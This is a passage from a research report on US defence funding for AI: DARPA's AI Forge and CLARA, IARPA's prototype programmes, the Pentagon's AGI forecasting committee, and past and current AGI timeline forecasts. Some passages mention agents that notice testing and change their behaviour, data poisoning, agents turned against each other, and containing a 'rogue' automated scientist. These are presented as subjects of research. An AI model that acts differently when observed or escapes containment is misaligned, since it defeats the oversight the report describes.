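Companies were soon reporting results in the same area. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728 on a well-known list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Lean checked the proof. People first had to decide what Erdős meant, because his wording allowed trivial answers. In February a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research, with the answers encrypted. OpenAI at first thought six of its solutions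 were probably correct, then withdrew one. Google DeepMind claimed six correct solutions, based on the majority view of experts it had consulted, who disagreed about one.

The Erdős proof is therefore verified in the strict sense. Only humans checked the First Proof answers, which matters because OpenAI had believed its faulty proof before withdrawing it. Companies made larger claims later in 2026, so checking became even more important.

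These results partly meet DARPA's aim. A system that answers a research question must have found some way to break it up, so the companies had made progress on decomposition. DARPA also wanted *useful abstractions*, meaning new concepts or lemmas that other mathematicians would adopt. A system can answer a question somebody else has posed without producing one, and it may take years to see whether anybody adopts a new concept. DARPA seems to have been right that the field was ready, so ready that companies may do much of the programme's work before it ends. If they do, the most valuable part left for DARPA will be translation and checking.

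CLARA, a programme DARPA launched in February 2026, applies a similar idea to AI systems in general. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports DARPA's complaint that companies start with a language model and tack a reasoning program onto it, which gives only weak assurance that the whole system will behave properly. DARPA wants learning and reasoning joined much more closely, using reusable parts such as neural networks, probability models and logic programs, so that a system can learn from data and also give a proof that people can follow. CLARA thus takes up the old hope for a third wave of AI with a more definite method. However, the proof can only be as good as its premises. If the learned part mistakes an ambulance for a tank, the logical part may validly conclude that the ambulance is a legitimate target. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*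 (Ventsias, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense also backs this approach outside DARPA, through a five-year, $7.5 million grant to universities for joining machine learning with rule-based reasoning.

### AI Forge

In June 2026 DARPA opened AI Forge to universities. It had developed the programme with the National Science Foundation, working closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body at NIST. The agenda came out of a January workshop where eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), the programme manager, Matthew Marge, says that companies have the large models and computers, while universities do deep research and train people. He thinks some research needs both.

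The agenda itself, DARPA's *AI Forge* report on critical challenges, lists 15 challenges in three areas:

- **Interpretability** means making a system's behaviour understandable, for instance by tracing a failure back to an error many steps earlier.
- **Control** means getting a system to do what its operators intend, and keeping it within limits or stopping it when it does not.
- **Adversarial robustness** means keeping it working when somebody is trying to corrupt its training data, deceive it or turn its fellow agents against it.

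DARPA says private industry does not focus on these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly true. Several frontier companies publish research on interpretability and control, and any company that sells an agent that reads customers' email has a strong reason to stop strangers from hijacking it. DARPA's explanation is more plausible for needs such as moving an agent between networks with different levels of secrecy, or certifying a system for combat.

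The companies also helped choose the problems, and they stand to gain from the answers. The same was true of the researchers who supplied dates for Strategic Computing. Leaving the companies out would have been foolish, because they know better than anyone where their models fail. But they would have had little reason to propose research that might show their products were unfit for military use.

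One challenge is testing. DARPA's report claims that results from "static, observational benchmarks do not credibly predict real-world performance", and adds that a capable agent may notice it is being tested and behave differently. DARPA wants evaluators to intervene instead, for example by suddenly changing the surroundings mid-task, and to estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance.

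The report gives no data for the claim, which is too sweeping because a model that does much better on many benchmarks will usually be more useful as well. But there are good reasons to distrust an exact score, including the length of the tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a hundred-step task without an error only 37 per cent of the time, so a test made up of short tasks would greatly overstate its ability on long ones. An agent that can notice and undo its mistakes will do better than this, but a short test won't show that ability.

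This problem is also harder than AIQ's. AIQ's teams predict results on one set of test questions from results on another, while AI Forge calls for predictions about an agent in use, where conditions change and an enemy may change them on purpose.

DARPA's view of AI had changed by this time. In its 2024 AIQ solicitation, it wrote that AI was near human level in areas such as text generation, planning and games. In 2026 it wrote that scientific models were beginning "to surpass human subject matter expertise", and asked how anyone could then check the models' work and how to contain an automated scientist that went "rogue". Officials don't fund research on such questions if they think the systems are decades away. Still, neither document gives a date for general intelligence, and a model can surpass experts at predicting protein shapes without being able to do anything else.

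Lifelong Learning Machines studied systems that keep learning while in use. DARPA's AI Forge report takes the position that the military benefits of such learning outweigh its risks, even though an enemy could slowly corrupt a system by feeding it false data. The report assumes that such learning will be used and treats making it safe as the challenge.

#### One-year projects and moving targets

AI Forge's projects are much shorter than a normal DARPA programme. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge (2026) told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first-round limit was $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing, which teams request separately, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the contractor that runs the programme's online platform. A university may submit only one proposal per round.

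The selection method also differs. A governing council chooses which teams to invite to a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners, and the non-profit Riverside Research negotiates the contracts. A council is likely to represent the agencies' needs better than a single manager would, but it may be less willing to back an unusual proposal that only one member believes in.

DARPA revises the AI Forge challenges every six months, so the agenda will change at least once during a one-year project. This suits a fast-moving field, but it makes progress harder to judge than it was with the fixed speech targets of 1971. Somebody will have to keep the old versions and check whether each problem left the list because researchers solved it or because the sponsors lost interest.

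The second version, as listed by GovSignals, adds an area called AI assurance, which includes checking scientific work done by systems that exceed human expertise. The first version listed that as an interpretability challenge. The second version's control area includes autonomous research and experimentation.

AI Forge has attracted plenty of interest but has yet to show results. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses from universities to its request for information. DARPA takes these as proof of urgent national demand, though the offer of money and free access to frontier models might explain them just as well. In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* shows that the first round had closed to applicants by then, and the organisers promised to release the next timetable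 on 23 October. DARPA's page had not named any winners by 24 October.

### IARPA buys prototypes

IARPA has moved closer to the companies in a different way. In April 2026 it launched five AI programmes in which firms build prototypes for intelligence work. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes them:

- **ARCADE:** an assistant that reads circuit diagrams and data sheets and helps engineers to choose components.
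- **COSMIC:** an AI agent that answers intelligence questions from commercial satellite data and public information about places.
- **DECIPHER:** software that detects slang and coded language, works out what it means and follows how the meaning changes.
- **LocUS:** a way to tell where somebody filmed a video from its sounds and images.
- **MOVES:** video analysis to help assess neurological conditions at a distance.

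IARPA is paying for these through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules and are meant to attract companies that do not normally work for the government. To qualify, a project must do at least one of three things: give a significant role to a non-profit research institution or a firm that is not a traditional defence contractor, limit its main non-federal participants to such firms and small businesses, or get at least a third of its money from outside the federal government.

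The new programmes start from what analysts and engineers need, whereas MICrONS started from a scientific question. A company could probably build most of the new ones around an existing model. They are therefore more likely than MICrONS to produce something the agencies can use, but less likely to reveal anything new about intelligence. If COSMIC answers its questions well, IARPA will struggle, as DARPA did after the AI Cyber Challenge, to work out how much of the credit belongs to the company that trained the model.

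GovSignals lists IARPA among the government sponsors of AI Forge, so the agency has not given up university research on AI altogether. AI Forge pays universities, which are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences. The prototype programmes, by contrast, are open to commercial firms and are meant to get a working tool to intelligence officers quickly.

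## The Pentagon committee charged with forecasting general intelligence

DARPA's funding process does not require anyone to estimate when general intelligence will arrive, but in December 2025 Congress gave a task much closer to that to a committee of generals, admirals and senior civilians. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must analyse where AI is heading, including towards AGI, and the Department of Defense must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027.

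### From an AGI committee to an "AI futures" committee

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced the original bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), on 31 July 2025. It would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress enacted the final version on 18 December. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the full text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The members, the report's deadline and the list of technologies hardly changed between the two versions, but much of the rest did.

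| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory to analyse | The "current" one | The "forecasted" one, over several time horizons |
| Technologies | Those that "would support achievement of" AGI | Those that "could enable" AGI |
| Strategy | For adopting AGI | For adopting, governing and overseeing advanced or general-purpose AI |
| Money | Required resources, including new methods such as loans and purchase commitments | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
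| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Adds technical guardrails and ways for people to override AI |
| Meetings | No rule | At least once every three months |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | No |

The change from "current" to "forecasted" matters most. Under Rounds's wording, officials could have described what AI could already do and which way it was moving. They now have to look ahead, but Congress did not say how far, ask for a date or a probability, or specify whose forecast to use. The committee could comply by summarising existing predictions by companies and academics, without making its own judgement about the arrival of general intelligence.

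The final text also depends less on whether AGI is possible. The committee's first duty is to write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI. An official who thinks AGI is impossible could still write that policy. But the threshold moves with every new model, so a policy written in January 2027 for systems that do not yet exist might apply to a product on sale that summer.

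### Six duties and a short life

Besides writing the policy and analysing the forecast trajectory, the committee must:

- assess where US adversaries may be heading in their use of AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- work out how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect operations and the commanders who run them;
- develop a strategy for adopting and controlling such systems, with measurable goals;
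- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop defences.

Congress listed the technologies the forecast should cover: current and emerging models, including frontier models and "world models" (which predict how their surroundings will change); algorithms for AI agents; neuromorphic (brain-like) computing, which DARPA funded through SyNAPSE; uses of cognitive science in designing AI; infrastructure; and new chip designs. The committee may add others. The list is a reasonable guide to where to look, but it doesn't show how much each technology matters, so writing a chapter on each would not produce a forecast. Frontier models already have wide military use, while no neuromorphic chip can run any of the largest ones.

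The committee also might have time to meet only three or four times before its report is due, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act's AI provisions. Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues think it could push the department to prepare for AGI, as similar bodies have done for software and autonomous systems, but could also become a box-checking exercise.

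The committee's timetable clashes with another part of the same act. Section 1533 requires a separate team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Basumallik and colleagues explain that the framework is due in June 2027 and that the department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems with it. The steering committee must therefore report on future systems about four months before the framework for assessing current ones is due. The committee will cease to exist on 31 December 2027, one day before the deadline for the assessments.

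That end date also prevents the committee from checking any prediction about 2028 or later. DARPA's programme managers have the same problem because their terms are short. But the department has to publish the unclassified part of the committee's report, so outsiders could check a dated forecast after the committee has gone. Officials may, however, put sensitive material in a classified annex, and that might well include a candid estimate of when AGI will arrive.

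### How close is something nobody has defined?

Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier version of the act defined AGI in the same words as Rounds's bill. When negotiators published their compromise text in December 2025, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the subject to readers.

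Rounds had defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". IBM's version requires a system to match people across *any* task. That one word can move a forecast by years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best system matched people on 40 of 100 representative tasks in 2024 and on 60 in 2026. If it kept gaining ten tasks a year, it would have passed "most" during 2025 but would not reach "any" until 2030. (The last few tasks would probably take longer than a straight line suggests.)

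In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a different, though not stricter, definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). He would count a system as AGI if it matched or exceeded human *experts* across a wide variety of domains, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications; cyber offence; model autonomy; persuasion; research and development; and self-improvement.

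Two imaginary systems show how the definitions differ. The table is based on reading "human intelligence" in Rounds's definition as an ordinary person's intelligence, and Harrigan's definition as requiring all six domains.

| System | Ordinary tasks on which it matches people | Listed domains in which it matches experts | Rounds | Harrigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good general assistant | 85 of 100 | 2 of 6 | AGI | Not AGI |
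| B, a powerful but uneven specialist | 45 of 100 | 6 of 6 | Not AGI | AGI |

Officials who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. If system A existed today and system B were three years away, an official using Rounds's definition would say that AGI had arrived, while one using Harrigan's would say that it was three years off. If B came first, their answers would be reversed. IBM's definition would exclude both systems.

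Harrigan's definition suits threat assessment, because B would be more dangerous in an enemy's hands than A. Rounds's is better for estimating how much of the department's own staff work a machine could do. Both are imprecise. A company could claim that its model has the "potential" to match people if given better tools. It is also unclear what human expert performance would mean in "model autonomy", since humans are not models.

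The 1971 speech panel left "graceful" interaction undefined, so nobody could score it afterwards. The committee could avoid that mistake by writing its own definition of general intelligence, or by choosing several levels of ability and forecasting each separately. Section 1535 doesn't prohibit or require either approach.

### Whose technical judgement?

Congress named 13 officials to the committee. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The others are the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the second-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, and four under secretaries, who are responsible for acquisition, research and engineering, intelligence, and the budget.

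DARPA is not on the list. Its director reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who could pass DARPA's views to the committee. The Secretary of Defense may also add representatives from innovation centres and any other part of the department, including DARPA.

When Rounds introduced his bill, the chief AI officer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, but in August 2025 the department moved the AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. One of the committee's two most obvious sources of technical judgement therefore now works for the other. If the under secretary has firm views on AGI, an AI officer who disagrees would have to contradict a superior in front of the service chiefs' deputies.

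The committee's high rank is useful because several of its duties concern training, budgets and command. A group of researchers could write a better forecast, but it could not order the Navy to act on it. The members will still need technical help. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy principals will delegate the work to less powerful subordinates, who might satisfy Congress's requirements and leave the hard disagreements for later. Delegation might help the forecast itself, though, because a subordinate is more likely to have time to read the evidence.

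A seat for DARPA would not guarantee accurate forecasts either, since its officials underestimated what larger language models would be able to do. DARPA might help more by sharing its experience with misleading tests, which a committee extrapolating from benchmark scores ought to hear about. The committee could also draw on outside scientists, such as the JASON advisory group, which studied AGI for the department in 2017.

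The members also have a conflict of interest, like the one in Strategic Computing. They must both forecast AI's progress and say what money, staff and infrastructure the department needs for it, and a forecast that AGI is close would support a larger request. They may also face pressure not to report dangers that would slow adoption. Kraus quotes the department's January 2026 AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

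### Has the committee met?

Congress gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether he had done so or whether the committee had met. They add that this is not necessarily cause for concern, because the act does not require the department to announce either event.

At least one senator was interested before then. On 3 March, Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days, or by 2 May. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent", but that was the reporter's word and doesn't show that anyone had formed it.

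In his letter, reproduced in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks suggested six subjects for the committee, nearly all about China. He asked which Chinese companies and scientists matter most, how Chinese officials think about AGI, and whether the United States could detect advanced AI in a secret data centre. He also asked whether AI systems might become good enough at AI research to give one country a lasting lead. He did not ask when AGI would arrive, and wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow.

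He asked how well the department can predict the capabilities of Chinese frontier systems before their release, a question that would be especially useful for forecasting. Chinese companies release new models often, so officials could write down a prediction before each launch and find out within months whether it was right. A record of these predictions would show how much to trust the department's longer forecasts, and the committee could start one before settling the definition of AGI.

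The chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave written testimony to a House subcommittee six weeks after the April deadline. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentions neither AGI nor the committee, even though the act makes him a member of it. He wrote about AI that had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a current operation, a department AI platform with more than 1.2 million users, and the lessons of earlier projects. He also described planned computing centres of 100 megawatts or more, where the department could train the largest models on classified data. The committee is supposed to study this kind of infrastructure.

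The omission is only weak evidence about the committee, because the hearing covered what his office was delivering. It does suggest that the officer most responsible for AI was spending his time getting existing systems into use. On 23 September he told an audience in Washington that AI was "accelerating quite rapidly" and rejected calls to slow it down, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He is one of the people who must help forecast the pace of AI, but he gave no date and did not say what he expected the acceleration to produce.

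By mid-November 2026 the department did not appear to have made any of the following public:

- whether the committee exists, or has held a meeting;
- whether it has members beyond the 13 officials in the act, and whether any come from DARPA;
- whether Banks's staff got their briefing;
- how the committee defines AGI, and whose forecasts it is using.

The committee's report will go to a different Congress from the one that ordered it, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts new leaders on the defence committees and reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues think that pressure from Congress could keep the forecasting committee working during the 11 months between its report and its end date. It is unclear whether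 the new leaders will take an interest in it.

### The AGI Preparedness Initiative

Some members of Congress wanted something more permanent. In March 2026 With Honor, an organisation that supports veterans in Congress, listed proposals for the next defence act in *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026). One would have made the chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. Harrigan's amendment of 16 June, which contains the definition above, developed a similar idea over 17 pages.

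Harrigan proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief AI officer. It would run war games about AGI, plan the government's response to a crisis, and define tiers of AGI for the department. Tiers would deal with much of the problem of defining AGI, because officials could forecast each one separately. A special cell would also keep a classified database on China's military AI programmes, including "assessed capability timelines". Those timelines would be actual forecasts of when capabilities will arrive, but they would concern China and would not be public.

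The proposal went further than section 1535 in other ways:

- **Staff:** at least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and staff would spend periods of at least 90 days working at AI laboratories and companies.
- **Accountability:** the chief AI officer would set measurable benchmarks for each of the office's duties within 180 days, then explain every one it missed.
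- **DARPA:** its director would help to coordinate research on countermeasures against adversaries' military AI.
- **A government AGI:** the office would assess whether the department should lead a centralised, highly secure project to build AGI itself.

The last item differs greatly from DARPA's usual practice of paying others to develop components, although Harrigan asked only for an assessment. It also fits poorly with Stanley's testimony that the department must use commercial innovation and not compete with it.

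Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee had already approved its version of the act on 4 June, so Harrigan was seeking to amend the bill before the full House voted on it. The House passed its bill in July. The submitted text of the amendment doesn't show whether the House accepted it, but it was not law by mid-November. The Senate had not passed its own bill, because of disputes over total spending and the conflict with Iran, and negotiators were still trying to reconcile the two versions. The Legal 500 expected no vote before December. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine thought the act and the defence budget would be settled together.

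### An AI office short of people

Harrigan's plan would have added a lot of work to an office already struggling with some of its existing work. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the department carries out its policy on responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that the chief AI officer had problems with staffing and collaboration. It recommended action to meet the office's workforce needs. It also recommended that the officer define roles, responsibilities and a meeting frequency for the forum where parts of the department discuss such issues.

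The steering committee has no staff of its own, and the AI office is an obvious place for it to find some. That office also leads the team developing the assessment framework under section 1533. GAO's staffing finding may therefore be relevant to the committee, although GAO was not auditing it and a shortage of people for one policy does not prove a shortage for forecasting. The finding about collaboration may matter even more, because the committee must reach agreement among all the services. GAO adds that the department has repeatedly reorganised its AI bodies since 2018, including by closing the Joint AI Center in 2022.

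### The White House and "super intelligence"

While the Pentagon's committee stayed out of public view, the White House set up a more visible group. On 29 September 2026 the White House presented an executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order is titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others.

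The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, described its work in an interview on 12 October. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, it is examining the risks and opportunities of increasingly advanced AI, how the government could verify companies' safety claims, and how to stay ahead of other countries. The Pentagon committee must study several of the same subjects, particularly risks, controls and adversaries, but Congress told it to concentrate on military use, while Kupor talked mostly about companies and the government as a whole. In MeriTalk's account, he did not mention a forecast of AGI.

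The two groups could help each other. Banks had said that answering several of his questions would require the intelligence agencies, which Clayton oversees, and IARPA is part of Clayton's office. If the force wants to know how soon companies will build systems that are hard to control, the committee's forecast should help. The groups could also duplicate each other's work, or the force could settle the main policy questions before the committee reports. The Justice Department has since added a Super Intelligence Task Force, which ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Neither the White House nor the Pentagon appears to have explained publicly how the force and the steering committee will divide the subject.

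The administration's new vocabulary will make the committee's forecast harder to interpret. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, which goes beyond AGI. The administration uses "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence", a term Trump has said he is banning, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its usage therefore covers even an ordinary chatbot. Congress used "artificial general intelligence" in section 1535, which an executive order cannot rewrite, so the Deputy Secretary will still have to answer questions about AGI. If the report forecasts the arrival of "super intelligence" without defining it, readers may not be able to tell whether it means software that more than a million defence staff already use or a machine that nobody has built.

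## How the funders' judgements compare with those of researchers, companies and forecasters

The forecast that Congress ordered in section 1535 would be a novelty. DARPA and IARPA officials often describe what AI cannot yet do, but they rarely say in public when a machine will match people at most intellectual work. The nearest they have come is a handful of remarks, none of which gives a year or a probability for AGI. (There may be estimates in classified papers, or in talks that nobody recorded.)

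### Remarks without dates

The closest thing to a date comes from *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which J.C.R. Licklider published in 1960, two years before he became the first head of DARPA's computing office. It cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. Licklider wanted to build computers that worked closely with people in the meantime, which he allowed might last 10 years or 500. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but he didn't need a more precise one, because a computer that helps people think would be worth funding in either case.

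Later officials were vaguer about timing. David Gunning said in 2006 that full human intelligence was very far away. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, told Eaves (2017) that the three defence technologies that worried him most were AI, biotechnology and cyber technology. That is a judgement about danger rather than timing.

DARPA's meeting for prospective performers on 2 November 2023 is more useful because officials made some short-term judgements that can now be checked. Kathleen Fisher called talk of imminent AGI too optimistic. DARPA officials also said that frontier models were improving a little more slowly, partly because a chip shortage had delayed work on GPT-5, and that this gave the agency "a little bit of breathing space". One official expected AI to write routine code soon but found it "inconceivable" that good programmers would lose their jobs in the foreseeable future.

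GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025, so DARPA got its breathing space from that product. But the slowdown did not last. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, found that the best models' scores on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That is much more than routine code, though Anthropic still employs programmers.

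### 2016–2017: JASON and the machine-learning researchers

In the summer of 2016, the Pentagon and a team of academics asked experts about general intelligence within days of each other. The Pentagon asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that advises the government. The project's sponsor called it a study of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and argued in its instructions that the Pentagon had to develop the science behind AGI if it wanted machines that could cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

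JASON was much less keen. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* uses Wikipedia's definition of AGI, a machine that can "perform any intellectual task that a human being can". It also describes AGI as able to sustain long-term goals and intent. These are separate requirements, since a system might be able to do every intellectual task without having goals of its own.

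The sponsor asked four questions, which JASON answered briefly:

- **Have researchers found a general way for machines to acquire knowledge?** "Generally speaking, no." Progress was broad but still came one domain at a time.
- **Can they build elements of general reasoning and planning for open, uncertain settings?** Deep learning worked in some of these settings, such as city driving, but without creating elements of general intelligence.
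- **Does brain science explain social thinking well enough to design systems that people trust and that represent users' goals?** Not for trust, though work on users' goals had considerable potential.
- **Can anybody check that such systems will do what people want?** Methods for this were immature.

JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI, mainly because people had repeatedly mistaken narrow successes for general ones. In 1997 the *New York Times* had suggested that a computer able to beat a Go champion would show that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016 by combining neural networks with fast search and practice against itself, but it could not do anything else. JASON concluded that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly".

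In one example, JASON identified how the field might become more general, but it did not base its study's conclusions on this. A person looking at a picture of a street scene with an accordion player can discuss whether a passer-by is likely to put money in the player's bag. No machine could do so in 2016, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning would manage it with enough data about human activities. By late 2023, chatbots could discuss such a picture.

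JASON advised the department to keep its AGI portfolio "modest" and to give significant support to AI that helps people do their work. This judgement about readiness holds up better than the reasoning behind it. The AGI researchers of 2017 were a small group, and many of them worked on cognitive architectures. The systems that later made AI more general came from mainstream machine learning, so a large grant to the AGI specialists might well not have supported the work that led to them.

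JASON gave no date either. It quoted a study of AI's prospects to 2030, in which a panel of AI researchers thought machines with their own long-term goals were unlikely in the near future. The Federation of American Scientists went further in its summary of JASON's report, saying that sentient machines were "somewhere far over the horizon" and might always be fiction. JASON had reported no signs of a revolution, but it had not estimated how far away such machines might be.

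*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) did ask for dates, in a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied, most of them from universities. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three estimates of probability against time, then averaged the curves. The average curve gave a 10 per cent chance of such machines within nine years, by 2025, and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, by 2061.

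Other respondents were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. This should come no later than machines that can do every task, yet their average probability reached 50 per cent only after 122 years. Asking people to name the year for a given probability also produced dates roughly 29 per cent nearer than asking them to give the probability for a given year.

JASON's finding is compatible with the survey's median, because someone who gives even odds by 2061 would not expect to see a revolution in 2017. The average of 10 per cent by 2025 is harder to reconcile with the finding, though it could reflect the views of a minority. If one in five researchers gave even odds within nine years and everyone else gave zero, the average would also be 10 per cent. Still, a chance of that size might have justified a small study of what the department should do if AGI came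 early, but JASON could not weigh the chance because it never estimated it.

The survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Researchers gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, which did not happen. They did not expect a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, until about 2050. In November 2025, about 25 years earlier than they expected, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, when the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so this was not quite the same as sitting the exam.

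The AI researchers surveyed expected their own job to take the longest to automate. Their median estimate for when a machine could replace an AI researcher was between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. This is inconsistent with the estimate of 45 years for machines to do every task, because AI research is one of those tasks.

### 2018–2020: doubts about learning and bets on scale

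In May 2019, DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, told reporters that the statistical learning methods of the time had many successes but lacked robust foundations, and that nobody could yet rely on them alone where safety was critical (Defense Writers Group, 2019). About a third of DARPA's 250 programmes were building AI, making it more robust or applying it aggressively. DARPA did not know what the third wave of AI would look like, so it was funding many small projects to find out. It had awarded them nearly $50 million since the previous September.

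The companies betting on scale were asking a different question, which was whether the same methods would keep improving if they used more computing power. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, half of what DARPA had set aside for AI Next over five years. The following January OpenAI researchers published measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's error in predicting text, called its loss, fell smoothly as the model grew:

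loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ number of weights)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of about 2.3 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, the size of GPT-2, and 1.6 for one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. That halves the perplexity, from about ten to about five. The company therefore had reason to expect that a model a hundred times larger would be better, but building it was still a gamble because the formula did not show what the model would be able to do.

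Highnam was right about the weak foundations, which were still on DARPA's research agenda in 2026. DARPA underrated scale, but university researchers did no better. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey in which they gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. Those who had answered both surveys moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Researchers moved their forecasts earlier only after ChatGPT was released. When Grace and a different team surveyed 2,778 authors in late 2023, the date for even odds on the original question was 2047.

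### 2023–2026: a gap of two decades

By 2023 some company leaders were giving much earlier dates. In May, six months before Fisher's remark, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that human-level AI could be just a few years away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). Richard Socher, who ran an AI search company, told Business Insider that AI would automate 80 per cent of jobs in three to five years, and that this would count as AGI in an economic sense (*Here's how far we are from AGI*). He expected a system that could also learn, see and move like a person to take longer. In November 2024 DARPA's computing office was hoping to hire managers to study AGI, but it still gave no date for when AGI would arrive.

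The Pentagon's documents of 2026, including DARPA's AI Forge agenda, do not supply a date to compare with the newest forecasts. Other groups have been more specific:

- **The Forecasting Research Institute**, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert's date is 2050. For superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, it is 2047.
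- **Metaculus**, a public forecasting site, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" on 26 July.
- **OpenAI**, in *Research acceleration* (2026), set itself a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
- **AI Futures**, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months.

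Much of the range in dates comes from differing definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus's weaker question requires a system to pass only a few specified tests, while its stronger one includes assembling a model car. OpenAI's target covers a single job, and it also differs from a median forecast because a company may choose a target date that it expects to miss.

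The institute's 2050 is also later than it looks, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. If half of an 80 per cent chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by then is only about 40 per cent. (This treats the panel's medians as though they were one person's beliefs, so it is approximate.)

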